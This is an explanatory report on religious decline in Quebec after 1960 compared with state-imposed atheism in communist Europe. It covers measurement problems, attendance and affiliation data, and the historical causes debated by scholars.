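# Voluntary secularization in Quebec and Western Europe compared with coerced atheism

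## What is being compared, and how can religious change be measured?

Quebec, Canada's mostly French-speaking province, was strongly Catholic until about 1960. Large numbers of Quebecers then stopped going to Mass, though no government punished anyone for worshipping, and they have not come back. In the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, communist governments spent decades trying to make people give up religion by closing churches, ridiculing believers and obstructing their careers. After those governments fell between 1989 and 1991, religion partly recovered.

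Comparing the two histories suggests the hypothesis that voluntary religious change is harder to reverse than imposed change. People who gave way to threats may keep their old convictions in private and act on them again when the threats stop, whereas people who drifted away voluntarily have no such convictions to return to. Schühly and Mueller (1997) gave an early reason to doubt this hypothesis. In *Secularization in Eastern and Western Europe*, they thought that forced secularization might prove one of the longest-lasting effects of communist rule. If they were right, forced secularization can last as long as voluntary secularization.

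Secularization is the decline of religious practice, belief and affiliation in a population, and of religious control over its institutions. In this report, voluntary secularization means religious decline in a society where the state does not punish people for being religious. Coerced atheism means a state's use of penalties, propaganda and schooling to make people abandon religion. Coerced atheism is therefore a policy, which may fail, whereas voluntary secularization is an outcome.

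### Affiliation, belief and practice

Affiliation is naming a religion as one's own, belief is holding its teachings to be true, and practice is taking part in its worship. A woman in Montreal might write "Catholic" on the census form, have her children baptised and go to Mass at Christmas, but doubt that God exists. She would score high on affiliation and low on belief and practice. Her neighbour may pray every night but belong to no church.

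The sociologist David Voas calls the loose attachment between religious commitment and indifference "fuzzy fidelity". In *Can the State Accelerate the Secular Transition?*, Stolz, Pollack and De Graaf (2020) classify people as fuzzy if they are neither religious nor secular. They count people as religious if they rate their own religiosity at 7 or more on an 11-point scale and either rate the importance of religion in their lives at 7 or more or attend a service at least monthly. They count people as secular if both ratings are 3 or less and they pray and attend services only on special holy days, if at all.

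The choice of measure matters because participation, belief and affiliation do not decline at the same time. In *The three stages of religious decline around the world*, Stolz, de Graaf and colleagues (2025) compared adults under 40 with older adults in 111 countries. In Senegal, the young attend worship less than the old but are just as likely to identify with a religion and to find it important. In Denmark, which is far more secular, the gap between young and old is overwhelmingly in affiliation. The researchers propose that participation declines first, then the importance people attach to religion (which they measure in place of belief), and finally affiliation, because attending takes time and energy while keeping a label takes almost none. By their account, participation in Europe began to fall in the nineteenth century, and affiliation only in the 1960s.

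Most of this evidence comes from countries observed at about the same time but at different stages of a process estimated to last close to 250 years. The test over time covers 17 countries and some forty years of that process. Still, comparing Mass attendance in Quebec with the share of people in Russia who call themselves Orthodox would be misleading, because it would pair the most demanding measure with the least demanding. Taking up a religious label again also requires as little effort as keeping it.

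### Cohort effects and period effects

Religious change can come from cohort effects, in which each generation differs from the last, or from period effects, in which people of all ages change at the same time, for example after a war or a decree.

In a hypothetical town of 300 adults, a hundred each are old, middle-aged and young. Eighty of the old, sixty of the middle-aged and forty of the young go to church every week, which makes 180 people, or 60 percent. If nobody ever changes their habits, then a generation later the old have died, the other two groups have moved up a place, and a new group of young adults has arrived, of whom only twenty attend. Attendance by age group is now 60, 40 and 20, or 120 people, 40 percent of the town. Attendance would fall to the same figures in every age group if a government instead frightened twenty people in each of the original groups out of church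 within a single year.

The two towns have the same totals and age profiles, but very different prospects for a return to church. In the town where people stopped attending out of fear, sixty living adults remember the hymns and could be back next Sunday. In the other town nobody has lapsed, so the church would need converts.

A single survey taken afterwards could not distinguish the towns. It could not even establish a decline, because people may grow more devout as they age. Pew Research Center's *The Whys and Hows of Generations Research* (2015) lists this life-cycle effect alongside period and cohort effects. The three are hard to separate partly because birth year equals survey year minus age, so any two of these values determine the third. Pew Research Center's *Assessing the effects of generation using age-period-cohort analysis* therefore recommends data spanning fifty years or more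 and a statistical model, though the model's assumptions may not hold.

One effect can also turn into the other. Stolz, Pollack and De Graaf argue that in East Germany, state pressure drove adults of all ages out of the churches in the 1950s, and most parents stopped bringing up their children in the faith. That broke religious transmission, the passing of religion from parents and institutions to children. When those children became parents, they had little religion to pass on, so the decline could continue without further coercion.

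### Reversed, reversible, or not yet reversed

A change is reversible if it undoes itself, wholly or partly, once its cause is gone. When a system fails to return to its old state after the cause is gone, physicists call this hysteresis. The two can be told apart only after the cause has ended, which makes coerced and voluntary secularization hard to compare. Communist rule ended on known dates, so its aftermath can be observed. Nobody can date the end of whatever emptied the churches of Quebec. The theory that Stolz and colleagues extend to the whole world attributes religious decline to developments such as modern medicine and the welfare state, which meet some of the needs that religion used to meet. If that is the cause in Quebec, it is still operating, and the lack of a religious recovery there does not show that the decline is irreversible.

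Quebec's religious decline has not yet reversed, but the passage of time alone does not show whether it could.

The eastern evidence has a different weakness, because a rise in religion after 1990 might be either suppressed faith coming back into the open or something new. In the Orthodox and Muslim countries of the former communist world, Stolz and colleagues find that the young are about as religious as the old and sometimes more so, which their sequence does not predict. They explain this after the fact as the combined result of artificial suppression under communism and a nationalist revival following its collapse, and they expect the revival to pass. To the extent that nationalism produced the revival, the revival is poor evidence that the earlier change was reversible. If it does pass, it hardly counts as a rebound, which means a sustained rise after a decline.

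### The scale from force to choice

Secularization can range from voluntary to forced. At the forced extreme, a state jails clergy and closes churches. East Germany's rulers mostly used slightly milder pressure. Stolz and colleagues describe how they threatened the careers of Christians and the education of their children. The regime's Pioneer Organization, for children aged 6 to 14, was officially voluntary, but those who didn't join faced exclusion and ridicule. Schooling is harder to classify, because a state can replace religious lessons with lessons in its own ideology without punishing anyone, even though children don't choose the curriculum.

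Financial pressure comes further along the scale from state coercion to free choice. West Germany guaranteed freedom of religion but let the churches tax their members, so people could save money by leaving. *Losing My Religion as a Natural Experiment* (Stolz, Pollack and colleagues, 2021) names both taxes and state pressure as causes of departures from the German churches. The opinion of neighbours and relatives comes next, and at the far end people stop attending church without facing any pressure.

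"Voluntary" here means only that the state does not force people to give up religion. Incentives, schooling and considerable social pressure may still influence them. Social pressure may also favor religion. In a parish where everyone notices an empty seat, churchgoing is itself partly imposed, and attendance may fall because people stop noticing who is absent. That would fit the hypothesis, but with religion rather than atheism as the imposed practice that did not last.

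A person's place on the scale can also change. Wohlrab-Sahr (2011), in *"Forced" Secularity?*, draws on interviews with 24 East German families, in most cases with three generations present. She is certain that repression started the process, but argues that secularity lasted because people came to find it convincing, above all through the idea that science had overtaken faith. She applies the phrase "forced secularity" only to the two older generations, because the youngest grew up in a society that was already secular, often without questioning it.

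### Why attendance surveys run high

Most figures for religious practice come from asking people how often they attend services, and in North America the answers are not reliable. In 2005, Canadian government interviewers took people through a diary of a recent day, then asked about religious attendance near the end of the interview. Brenner (2012), in *Identity as a Determinant of the Overreporting of Church Attendance in Canada*, compared the two for 2,816 people whose diary day was a Sunday. Of the 551 who said they attended at least once a week, 309 had reported no service that Sunday. Some will have been regular churchgoers who missed a week, but even if that explains a quarter of the 309 cases, about 42 percent of the 551 overstated their attendance. Catholics had roughly twice the odds of Protestants of overstating it, which matters for a Catholic province, although Quebec did not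 differ significantly from Ontario.

People tend to overreport whatever their society approves of, which is called social desirability bias. In *How Many People Attend Religious Services?*, Lohr compares this to exaggerating one's gifts to charity. The bias weakens when there is no interviewer to impress. In 2013 the Public Religion Research Institute, an American polling organisation, surveyed 2,002 people by telephone and a similar group online. The religion reporter Cathy Lynn Grossman wrote that 15 percent of Catholics surveyed by telephone said they did not go to church, compared with 33 percent online.

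Brenner thinks that many people interpret a question about what they do as a question about who they are. In the Canadian data, the odds of overreporting were 47 times as high for people who called their religious beliefs very important as for those who gave them little or no importance. If he is right, a survey measure of practice is partly a measure of identity, and the three dimensions can't be neatly separated. A rival explanation is that religious people are more willing to answer surveys. Brenner (2018), in *Does Survey Nonresponse Bias Estimates of Religious Service Attendance?*, tested this around Boston by sending interviewers back to households that had not responded the first time, and found only small differences, none statistically significant.

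Phone location data can also measure attendance without asking people about it. In *Religious Worship Attendance in America*, Pope (2024) tracked about 2.1 million American smartphones for 47 weeks in 2019 and early 2020. Only 5 percent were taken to a place of worship on its main day of worship in at least 36 of those weeks, whereas about 22 percent of Americans say in surveys that they attend weekly. Counting visits on any day raised the figure to 9 percent, which Pope considers too high because it includes people dropping children off at a church preschool. The method misses worshippers who leave their phones at home and congregations that meet in rented halls. It recorded at least one visit for 73 percent of the phones, well above the 46 percent of people who say they attend at least yearly, perhaps because the surveys tell people to leave out funerals.

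Europeans report their religious attendance more accurately. *Exceptional behavior or exceptional identity?* (Brenner, 2011) compared surveys with time diaries in 14 countries over four decades. The gap between the two was much larger in the United States than elsewhere. Even in Ireland, where attendance was high, it was only about 4 to 8 percentage points. Western Europe's attendance figures are therefore more reliable than Quebec's.

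Surveys can still track a decline in churchgoing if people consistently exaggerate their attendance to the same degree. If people always claim twice their real attendance, a fall from 80 to 20 percent in surveys reflects a real fall from 40 to 10 percent, and both are declines of three quarters. But if churchgoing loses its prestige and people stop exaggerating, surveys will show a steeper decline than took place.

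### Counting believers under communism

For the communist countries, there is often no data series to correct. Norris and Inglehart (2004) explain in *A Religious Revival in Post-Communist Europe?* that these states wanted statistics on religion only as intelligence for dismantling it. The few Soviet-era surveys did not use representative national samples, and fear of punishment may have shaped the answers. Hungary was the only one of Europe's 27 post-communist nations to take part in the 1981 World Values Study.

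The main exception is the Soviet census of January 1937, taken at the height of Stalin's terror. Corley (1994), in *Believers' Responses to the 1937 and 1939 Soviet Censuses*, relies on Russian historians who say that Stalin himself had the question on religion included. *Pravda*, the party newspaper, announced on census day that the number of believers would be very small. But 55 million people, about 56 percent of those aged 16 and over, told a state official that they were believers. Some people hid from the enumerators because they had heard that the authorities would deport believers. Others had heard that churches would be built if enough believers were counted. Corley still judges the results broadly accurate.

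The Soviet government suppressed the results of the 1937 census, and arrested and executed the officials who had run it. Corley believes that the figures on religion were too accurate to publish. Merridale (1996), in *The 1937 census and the limits of Stalinist rule*, attributes the suppression largely to the evidence of deaths in the famine of 1932–33. No later Soviet census asked about religion.

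The 1937 figures also show the limits of a single count. Of people over 70, 93 percent called themselves believers, compared with 35 percent of those aged 16 to 19. The youngest group was born almost exactly when communist rule arrived, so the gap most naturally suggests that belief collapsed between generations, though some of it may be the ordinary effect of age, and some may be caution among young people with careers ahead of them.

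The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for publicly expressing a view one does not privately hold because of social or political pressure. Where this was common under communism, a rise in declared belief after 1989 includes both people who returned to religion and people who stopped hiding their faith. In North America the pressure was to appear religious, so part of the measured decline may come from people who stopped pretending to believe. Both errors exaggerate the contrast between Quebec and the communist countries.

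Norris and Inglehart work around the missing data by comparing generations in surveys from the 1990s, assuming that attitudes formed in youth leave lasting traces. This is a reasonable makeshift, but whether attitudes formed under pressure last is close to the question in dispute. Voas and Doebler, in *Secularization in Europe*, had surveys from 1990, 1999 and 2008 but still found no general consensus on what had happened in the East. Church records are some help where they survive. Stolz, Pollack and De Graaf used German records to go back to 1900 without relying on survey answers, though membership rolls record only affiliation.

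## What happened to religious practice in Quebec after 1960?

In the 1950s, Quebec's Catholics reported some of the highest church attendance that surveys have found in any modern society. In a 1945 Gallup poll, nearly nine in ten said they went to Mass every week. Pinto's *The Decline of Devotion* reports that attendance fell only from 88 percent in 1957 to 85 percent in 1965, but then dropped to 65 percent by 1970. The Quiet Revolution, in which the provincial government took over schools and hospitals from the Church, had begun in 1960.

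The origin of these early figures is hard to check. In *Secularization in la Belle Province*, Flatt (2017) traces the 88 percent figure to *Unknown Gods*, a 1993 book by the sociologist Reginald Bibby. Pinto names no survey for 1965 or 1970. In *La religion à la carte au Québec*, Bibby and Archambault (2008) cite the sociologist Hans Mol for a rate above 80 percent in the mid-1960s, which gives the 1965 figure some support and leaves the 1970 figure as the weakest of the three.

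### The bishops' lower figure

In a report to the Pope in the early 1980s, Quebec's Catholic bishops put regular Mass attendance at 60 percent in 1960 and 25 percent at the time of the report, according to Christianity Today's *Quebec’s Bishops Hope Their Dwindling Church Will Rebound*. *The Decline of the Catholic Religion*, on the history website La Révolution tranquille, gives a similar figure for the 1950s, with 40 percent of Quebecers no longer going regularly to Mass at their parish church. Neither publication gives a method for its figures.

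Exaggeration alone could explain the gap with the polls. If the true rate was 60 percent, about a third of the people who claimed weekly attendance in 1957 were overstating it. Brenner found an even higher proportion in Canadian data from 2005. But the bishops and the pollsters may also have measured different things. Pollsters questioned adults, whereas a headcount divided by all baptised Catholics would count infants and the bedridden as absent. People who heard Mass in a convent or hospital chapel would have told a pollster that they attended, but their parish priest would not have counted them.

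If the bishops were right, attendance had begun to fall before the Quiet Revolution or had never been as high as the polls suggested. Both sets of figures show a large decline afterwards. By the bishops' count, the number of regular worshippers fell by well over half in little more than twenty years.

### Monthly attendance since 1975

After 1970 the usual measure changes from weekly attendance to attendance at least once a month, an easier standard. The everyday meaning of "regular" practice also loosened. Bibby and Archambault quote the scholar Paul-André Turcotte, who observed that it meant attending Mass every Sunday in the 1960s and later two to four times a month.

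Bibby mailed questionnaires to about 1,500 Canadian adults every five years from 1975 to 2005. The share of all Quebec residents who reported attending services at least monthly fell from 42 percent in 1975 to 39 percent in 1985, 32 percent in 1995 and 22 percent in 2005. His Quebec samples were small. The 2005 sample had 378 people and a margin of error of about 6 points.

The other series is the General Social Survey, a much larger survey by Statistics Canada. It put monthly attendance in Quebec at 48 percent in 1986 and 17 percent in 2011. Pew Research Center's *Canada’s Changing Religious Landscape* compares these two figures, taking the first from a 2000 Statistics Canada report and calculating the second from the raw data. Pinto gives 29 percent for 1998. That year's survey questioned 10,700 people across Canada and counted monthly attendance as regular, according to ChristianWeek's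 *Canadian church attendance declines*. Elsewhere in his article, Pinto gives 29 percent as the share of Catholics who attend Mass on Sunday, apparently misreading a monthly figure for everyone as a weekly figure for Catholics.

In 1985 the government's survey gave a figure of 48 percent and Bibby's gave 39 percent. Bibby's figure may have been lower because the survey was done by post, without an interviewer. By the late 1990s the two series gave similar results.

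The General Social Survey covers everyone aged 15 and over, Catholic or not. According to Cornelissen's *Religiosity in Canada and its evolution from 1985 to 2019*, 51 percent of Quebec's Catholics and 48 percent of all its residents attended religious services monthly in 1985. In 2017 to 2019, the figure was 14 percent for both groups and 26 percent for Quebecers who belonged to other religions. Until 2004, interviewers did not ask people without a religion about attendance, and Cornelissen counts those people as non-attenders. He estimates that this lowers the earlier national figures by no more than a percentage point.

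| Year | Attendance | Who was surveyed | Where the figure appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 88% weekly | Catholics | Flatt, from Bibby's 1993 book |
| 1965 | 85% weekly | Catholics | Pinto, survey not named |
| 1970 | 65% weekly | Catholics (probably) | Pinto, survey not named |
| 1975 | 51% monthly | Catholics | Bibby and Archambault, postal survey |
| 1986 | 48% monthly | All residents aged 15 and over | Pew Research Center, General Social Survey |
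| 1998 | 29% monthly | All residents aged 15 and over | Pinto, General Social Survey |
| 2011 | 17% monthly | All residents aged 15 and over | Pew Research Center, General Social Survey |
| 2017–2019 | 14% monthly | All residents aged 15 and over | Cornelissen, General Social Survey |

The switch from weekly to monthly figures hides part of the decline. Anyone who attends weekly also attends monthly, so if the surveys are comparable, weekly attendance among Catholics in 1975 was at most 51 percent. That implies a fall of at least 34 points in the ten years after 1965. Later losses were smaller in points but still large relative to the shrinking share of Quebecers who attended monthly. That share fell by about 40 percent between 1986 and 1998, and by about the same proportion between 1998 and 2011.

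Weekly attendance is now very low. Pinto cites a 2008 Léger Marketing poll that put it at 6 percent of Quebec's Catholics. In The Catholic Register (2023), Pierre Murray, general secretary of the assembly of Quebec's bishops, estimated religious practice at between 2 and 5 percent, usually closer to 2. The newspaper compared his 2 percent with survey results for whole countries, including 14 percent for Canada, although his figure is an estimate and not a survey result.

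### Who stopped going

The decline began as a period effect and continued largely as a cohort effect. In 1965 polls, about 85 percent of Catholics said they went to Mass weekly. Nearly all the adults polled were born before 1946, since the oldest baby boomers were only 19. Ten years later, Bibby's survey found that only 59 percent of Catholics born before 1946 went even once a month. These figures come from different surveys, but a gap that large suggests that many people gave up weekly Mass in adulthood, after a thoroughly Catholic upbringing.

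Monthly attendance among the older generation barely changed between 1990 and 2005, going from 58 percent to 53 percent. Attendance among baby boomers, born between 1946 and 1965, started far lower and kept falling, from 31 percent in 1975 to 23 percent in 1990 and 12 percent in 2005. Among Catholics born after 1965, it fell from 23 percent in 1990 to 16 percent in 2005.

In 1975, Quebec had many lapsed adults who could have returned to religious practice. As a group, they did not do so over the next thirty years, and the baby boomers among them became even less observant.

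Bibby and Archambault expected monthly attendance among Quebec's Catholics to fall to around 15 percent by about 2025 as the older generation died. According to the General Social Survey, it had fallen to 14 percent by 2017 to 2019.

Religious practice declined first in the cities. Before the 1960s, Cardinal Paul-Émile Léger could boast that at seven every evening Montreal knelt to say the rosary with him. By 1975, only 37 percent of Montrealers attended a service monthly, compared with 50 percent of people elsewhere in the province. Thirty years later, both figures were just above 20 percent.

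### Clergy and family life

The Church lost staff as well as churchgoers. Ordinations of priests for Quebec peaked at 127 in 1963 and had dropped to 17 by 1988. Pinto, drawing partly on the bishops' internal records, counts about 8,800 diocesan priests in 1966, 6,400 in 1988 and 2,700 in 2005. Deaths and a lack of recruits account for some of the decline, but many priests and nuns also left religious life, and some took jobs in the expanding public services.

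The website La Révolution tranquille gives 45,000 nuns in 1961 and 28,000 in 1981, and attributes the fall to numerous departures. These totals may be unreliable, because the same table lists 46,000 priests in 1961, which cannot be reconciled with the bishops' figure of 8,800 diocesan priests in 1966. A column is probably mislabelled. According to the website, recruitment was already becoming harder before 1961, while the totals were still rising. This fits the bishops' description of a Church in some difficulty before the Quiet Revolution.

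Catholics also stopped following the Church's teaching on the family. Flatt writes that birth rates plummeted and abortion rates soared as attendance fell. Birth rates alone are weak evidence of religious change, because they fell in many other Western countries in the same period. Attitudes to marriage are stronger evidence. In Bibby's 2005 survey, 95 percent of Quebec Catholics who attended Mass less than monthly approved of unmarried couples living together, and 90 percent approved of such couples having children. Even among those who attended at least monthly, the figures were 68 and 65 percent. Among Canadians outside Quebec, religious or not, they were 69 and 50 percent.

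Quebec's practising Catholics were more accepting of unmarried parents than the general population of the other provinces. Attendance figures alone would not show this change in attitudes, because these Catholics still went to church.

### Cultural Catholicism

The decline in religious practice barely showed in the census for forty years. In 1961, 88 percent of Quebecers gave their religion as Catholic. In 2001, 83 percent still did, although only about a fifth of Quebecers in Bibby's surveys attended a service monthly. The share with no religion rose only from under 1 percent to 6 percent.

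Scholars use the term cultural Catholicism for this pattern of calling oneself Catholic and keeping some rites of passage but rarely attending Mass. In Bibby's 2005 survey, 87 percent of Quebec Catholics who attended less than monthly had asked the Church for a ceremony to mark a birth, 60 percent had asked for a wedding, and two thirds expected to ask for a funeral. Only 16 percent said they never attended a service. In 2000, 97 percent of Quebec Catholics who attended less than weekly said they were not open to switching to another religious tradition.

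The attachment could be strong enough to bring people into conflict with secular institutions. In 2017 a secular hospital in Quebec City that Catholics had founded took down a large crucifix after one complaint. Flatt reports that the hospital received 600 telephone calls and a petition with thousands of signatures, and put the crucifix back within a week.

Belief held up better than practice, at least at first. A survey of 1,263 Catholic high school students in Quebec, which coincided with the bishops' report, found that 18 percent attended church regularly and 92 percent believed in God. In 2005, 89 percent of infrequent attenders in Bibby's data still believed in God and 71 percent in the divinity of Jesus, though only 39 percent prayed every week.

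Cornelissen found that in 2017 to 2019, 40 percent of Quebecers had a religious affiliation but considered religious or spiritual beliefs not very important or not important at all to the way they lived. In the other provinces, the proportion ranged from 15 to 25 percent. In a 2014 poll cited in Jesuits of Canada's *The State of Religion and Faith in the Canadian Provinces*, 59 percent of Quebec's Catholics said they were Catholic because they had been baptised, and 32 percent said it was because they had faith.

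Bibby read the same attachment more hopefully. He asked Quebec Catholics who attended less than monthly whether they would become more involved if they were certain of the benefits for themselves or their family, and 63 percent answered "yes" or "maybe". He concluded that people still wanted religion and that the Church was failing to supply it in a form that touched their lives. But respondents had to assume there were benefits, which might be the main thing a lapsed Catholic doubts, and "maybe" is an easy answer to give. Attendance kept falling afterwards, which could mean either that the Church never made the right offer or that there was little demand.

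### The fall in affiliation since 2001

Affiliation has since begun to fall, as practice did earlier. The Jesuits of Canada and America (2022) report from government figures that the Catholic share of Quebec's population fell from 83 percent in 2001 to about 75 percent in 2011 and about 54 percent in 2021. The 2011 figure comes from a voluntary survey that replaced the compulsory census question that year, so the exact size of each drop is uncertain, but the overall loss of 29 points in twenty years is not in doubt. The share had fallen 5 points in the previous forty years.

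Some of the decline in the Catholic share reflects the growth of other religions. In Cornelissen's figures, which exclude children under 15, the Catholic share fell 25 points, from 87 percent in 1985 to 62 percent in 2017–2019. The share of people with another religion doubled from 9 to 18 percent, and the remainder, people with no religion, rose from about 4 to 20 percent. So roughly two thirds of the Catholic decline corresponds to growth in the share of people with no religion.

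The share of Quebecers counted as Catholic also depends on whether a question includes people with only a loose attachment to the religion. In a 2019 Angus Reid Institute poll, 55 percent of Quebecers identified as Catholic, or 64 percent including those who considered themselves only culturally Catholic. Canada's census asks about religion once every ten years, so the 2021 figure is the most recent from that source.

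Young adults account for much of the change. In 2017 to 2019, 30 percent of Quebecers born between 1980 and 1999 had no religion, compared with 7 percent of those born between 1940 and 1959. Among the younger group who had a religion, 62 percent attached little or no importance to their beliefs. In *Vers un catholicisme du ressenti ?*, Meunier and Perreault (2023) say that cultural Catholicism began to weaken in 2001, partly because of the arrival of new generations. A Catholic label that parents keep out of habit may mean little to children who have rarely been inside a church. Baptism, which once passed the label on almost automatically, has declined sharply, according to America (2021).

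Quebec thus fits the order of decline that Stolz and colleagues propose, in which affiliation falls last. Affiliation there fell steeply about 35 years after Mass attendance collapsed.

Murray said in 2023 that, since 2003, more than a quarter of Quebec's churches and chapels had closed, fallen into disuse or begun conversion to other purposes.

### Quebec and the rest of Canada

Religious practice declined across most of Canada, but Quebec's decline was the steepest. Between 1986 and 2011, monthly attendance fell by 31 percentage points in Quebec, 26 in the Atlantic provinces and 16 in the country as a whole, according to Pew Research Center. In British Columbia, it fell only from 26 to 23 percent.

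In 2011, Quebec ranked first among Canada's provinces in religious affiliation but last in attendance at services. Twelve percent of Quebecers had no religion, compared with 44 percent of British Columbians, yet a larger share of British Columbians attended services.

*Is Quebec Still a Catholically Distinct Society within Canada?* (2017) finds that Quebec remains distinct from other regions of Canada in Catholic affiliation and Mass attendance, but that the gap has narrowed over at least thirty years. Immigration has been adding Catholics elsewhere in Canada.

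There was disagreement about whether religion was recovering outside Quebec. In 2009 Bibby argued that Canadian church membership and attendance had rebounded over the previous two decades, while the media still described a steady decline (Cimino, 2010, *Canadian secularization*). His evidence included his 2005 survey, in which 34 percent of Canadians attended at least monthly, about the same share as around 1990. Among Catholics outside Quebec, monthly attendance fell from 62 percent in 1975 to 48 percent in 1990, then rose to 53 percent in 2005. Bibby called the national increase modest but thought it extremely important because it contradicted the idea that religion in modern societies can only decline.

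The sociologist David Eagle re-examined attendance between 1986 and 2008 and concluded in 2011 that the apparent recovery came from sampling error. Sampling error arises because a survey reaches only some of the population, who may happen to be more religious than the rest. Bibby's national results had a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points either way, so a rise of a few points from one survey to the next could be largely chance.

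The government's larger surveys support Eagle. They also show a high point in 2005, when 34 percent of Canadians reported monthly attendance, up from about 31 percent in 2001. The figure fell below 29 percent a year later and was 23 percent by 2019. Surveys can easily fluctuate that much, but millions of people are unlikely to have returned to church and left again within a year or so. Immigration also kept the national figures higher than those for people born in Canada. Between 1998 and 2011, monthly attendance stayed at 43 percent among immigrants but fell from 31 to 22 percent among the Canadian-born.

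Quebec was never part of the supposed recovery. Bibby himself described it as the only region where attendance fell steadily from 1985 to 2005.

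## Was the change in Quebec unforced?

No law in 1960s Quebec punished people for going to Mass. But the provincial government took over the Church's schools, hospitals and welfare services during that decade, and until then the Church had been powerful enough to pressure people who stayed away. Whether the decline was voluntary depends on why people stopped going to church and how freely they had gone before.

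### The Church before 1960

In the 1950s the Church had a virtual monopoly over education, health care and social services for French-speaking Quebecers, according to *Why the Quiet Revolution was "Quiet"* (Seljak, 1996). By 1962 more than 50,000 nuns, priests and brothers ran this system. The province had created a ministry of public instruction in 1868, but abolished it seven years later under pressure from the clergy. By the early 1960s Quebec had more than 1,500 school boards, each with its own programmes and textbooks. Only 13 percent of French Canadians finished grade 11, compared with 36 percent of English Canadians.

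As French Catholics took factory jobs in the early twentieth century, the Church also promoted Catholic labour unions, farmers' cooperatives, credit unions and newspapers, so that they could meet most needs of modern city life within Catholic institutions. Nationalists of the time wanted what Seljak calls an *Église-nation*, a nation built around its Church instead of a state. Elected government and big business remained outside the Church's control.

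Maurice Duplessis, premier from 1944 to 1959, declared Quebec a Catholic province and willingly promoted the Church's interests. Most rural and small-town priests supported his party, the Union Nationale. In a slogan of the period, heaven was blue, the party's colour, and hell was red, the colour of the Liberals. Some clergy opposed Duplessis. In 1949 Joseph Charbonneau, the archbishop of Montreal, backed 5,000 asbestos miners striking against a foreign company.

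It is much harder to establish what a person lost by staying away from Mass. Seljak gives no cases of people who suffered for it. He does report complaints that the Church kept the best posts in its schools, hospitals and charities for its own officials. A lapsed Catholic who taught or nursed for a religious order would have had reason to be discreet. For most people the penalty was probably the disapproval of relatives, neighbours and the parish priest.

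### The state takes over

Duplessis died in September 1959 and his successor four months later. In June 1960 the Liberals under Jean Lesage won the provincial election with the slogan "Things have to change". That year a teaching brother, Jean-Paul Desbiens, published a pseudonymous attack on Quebec's schools that quickly sold over 100,000 copies. The bishops condemned its criticism of traditional French-Canadian nationalism.

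The new government's bureaucracy grew by 42.6 percent between 1960 and 1965. By 1961 every Canadian province had joined a public hospital insurance plan, and Quebec later turned the religious orders' hospitals into public institutions over the orders' objections. The province also took charge of welfare and started a public pension plan in 1966.

Schools were the most contested part of the reform. A commission under Alphonse-Marie Parent began studying them in 1961, and in 1964 Quebec appointed its first education minister since 1875. The government raised the school-leaving age from 14 to 16, made schooling free up to grade 11 and standardised the curriculum. But the schools remained Catholic or Protestant, and religious instruction remained central. In *The Catholic Origins of Quebec's Quiet Revolution*, Gauvreau (2005) calls this bargain between bishops and ministers a concordat, the word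 for a treaty between the Pope and a state.

Some conservative Catholics thought the government was using force. In 1964 the Jesuit Richard Arès warned of "totalitarian democracy". He argued that Catholic families had created the Church's schools and hospitals and had voluntarily put the clergy in charge. A year later the nationalist writer François-Albert Angers accused the government of dictatorship. They had a point about the institutions, since the religious orders had not wanted to give up their hospitals. But the government did not threaten people for worshipping, and children who grew up while the churches were emptying still had Catholic lessons at school, whereas communist governments used schools to teach atheism. When Seljak wrote in the 1990s, most Quebec Catholics still insisted on a Catholic religious education for their children.

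The Church put up little resistance. Catholics argued on both sides of every major reform, and by 1970 the bishops had largely accepted the new order. In 1971 a Church commission chaired by the sociologist Fernand Dumont described the Church's loss of its official position as irreversible.

### Why people stopped going to Mass

The reasons a government takes over hospitals may differ from the reasons a family stops going to Mass. The older accounts of the Quiet Revolution explain the takeover better than the fall in attendance. In these accounts, Quebecers freed themselves from a clergy that had kept them poor and badly educated. Seljak describes a new middle class of university graduates who worked in the Church's bureaucracy and resented its undemocratic habits and their own blocked careers. This explains who wanted reform, but few churchgoers had such careers, and Seljak stresses that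 the reformers as a group never rejected religion.

Other historians see the Quiet Revolution as the end of a long process of industrialisation and urbanisation that the Church could not stop. In this view, which Behiels describes in *French-Canadian Catholicism*, the 1960s only completed what began soon after Canada's foundation in 1867. Gauvreau wrote in the journal *Church History* that the values of a mass-market consumer society replaced Christianity at a popular level. The website La Révolution tranquille adds that radio and television brought in values that conflicted with the Church's.

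Of the changes that came with modernisation, schooling has the best evidence that it weakens religion. *The Effect of Education on Religion* uses changes in Canada's compulsory schooling laws to separate the effect of education from existing differences between people who stay in school and people who leave. An extra year of schooling made people 4 percentage points less likely to identify with any religion later in life and lowered their religious participation. If the effect is the same for each year, two more years of compulsory school would lower affiliation by about 8 points among those who would otherwise have left at 14. But most of the people who stopped going to Mass in the late 1960s were adults who had already left school, and Quebecers continued to identify as Catholic until the end of the century. Schooling may therefore explain part of the later loss of affiliation, but it can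 hardly explain the sudden fall in attendance.

The rest of Canada also modernised. Block's *Religion And Irreligion In The Postwar World* describes how church involvement fell across the country in the 1960s while governments took over health, education and welfare from the churches. The share of Canadians with no religion rose from 0.4 percent in 1951 to 4.3 percent in 1971. Quebec was part of this wider decline, but a general cause cannot explain why its change was so much more dramatic.

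The Second Vatican Council, a meeting of the world's Catholic bishops from 1962 to 1965, changed the Church from within. Priests began to say Mass in the local language, Catholics could attend Mass on Saturday evening instead of Sunday, and women no longer had to cover their heads in church. More importantly for Quebec, the Council rejected the use of state power to impose a Catholic monopoly. Seljak argues that this undercut the conservatives who hoped to restore the old order, and let Catholics criticise the old Quebec while remaining good Catholics. This helps explain why the Church gave way so calmly. He also notes that many Quebecers took no interest in the Council's reforms.

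In 1968 Pope Paul VI's letter *Humanae vitae* upheld the ban on artificial contraception, disappointing Catholics who had hoped for further change. Quebec's fertility rate had been falling since 1960, and it halved in ten years, from 3.8 children per woman to 1.9, so the letter cannot have started the decline. But under its teaching many couples were living in sin, and some may have stopped going to church as a result. Like the Council, however, the letter applied to Catholics everywhere.

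Nationalism is one explanation specific to Quebec. Being French Canadian had meant being Catholic. In the 1960s a new nationalism defined the nation by its language and its provincial government, and *Postcolonial imaginaries in the West* argues that this nationalism, anticolonial in spirit, treated the Church as an obstacle to development and self-determination. A person could now skip Mass without seeming to desert the nation. But not all the new nationalists were hostile to religion. In September 1967 the Dominican journal *Maintenant*, edited by a priest, endorsed socialism and an independent Quebec. And if nationalism had turned people against Catholicism itself, they would probably have stopped calling themselves Catholic much sooner than they did.

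### Did Catholics prepare the change?

Gauvreau argues that the Quiet Revolution began in the 1930s, in youth movements that the bishops had founded to win workers and students back to the faith. He rejects the idea that secular reformers defeated a backward Church. Most of the movements' members were women. Many members took up personalism, a current of French Catholic thought that valued authentic personal commitment above obedience and routine.

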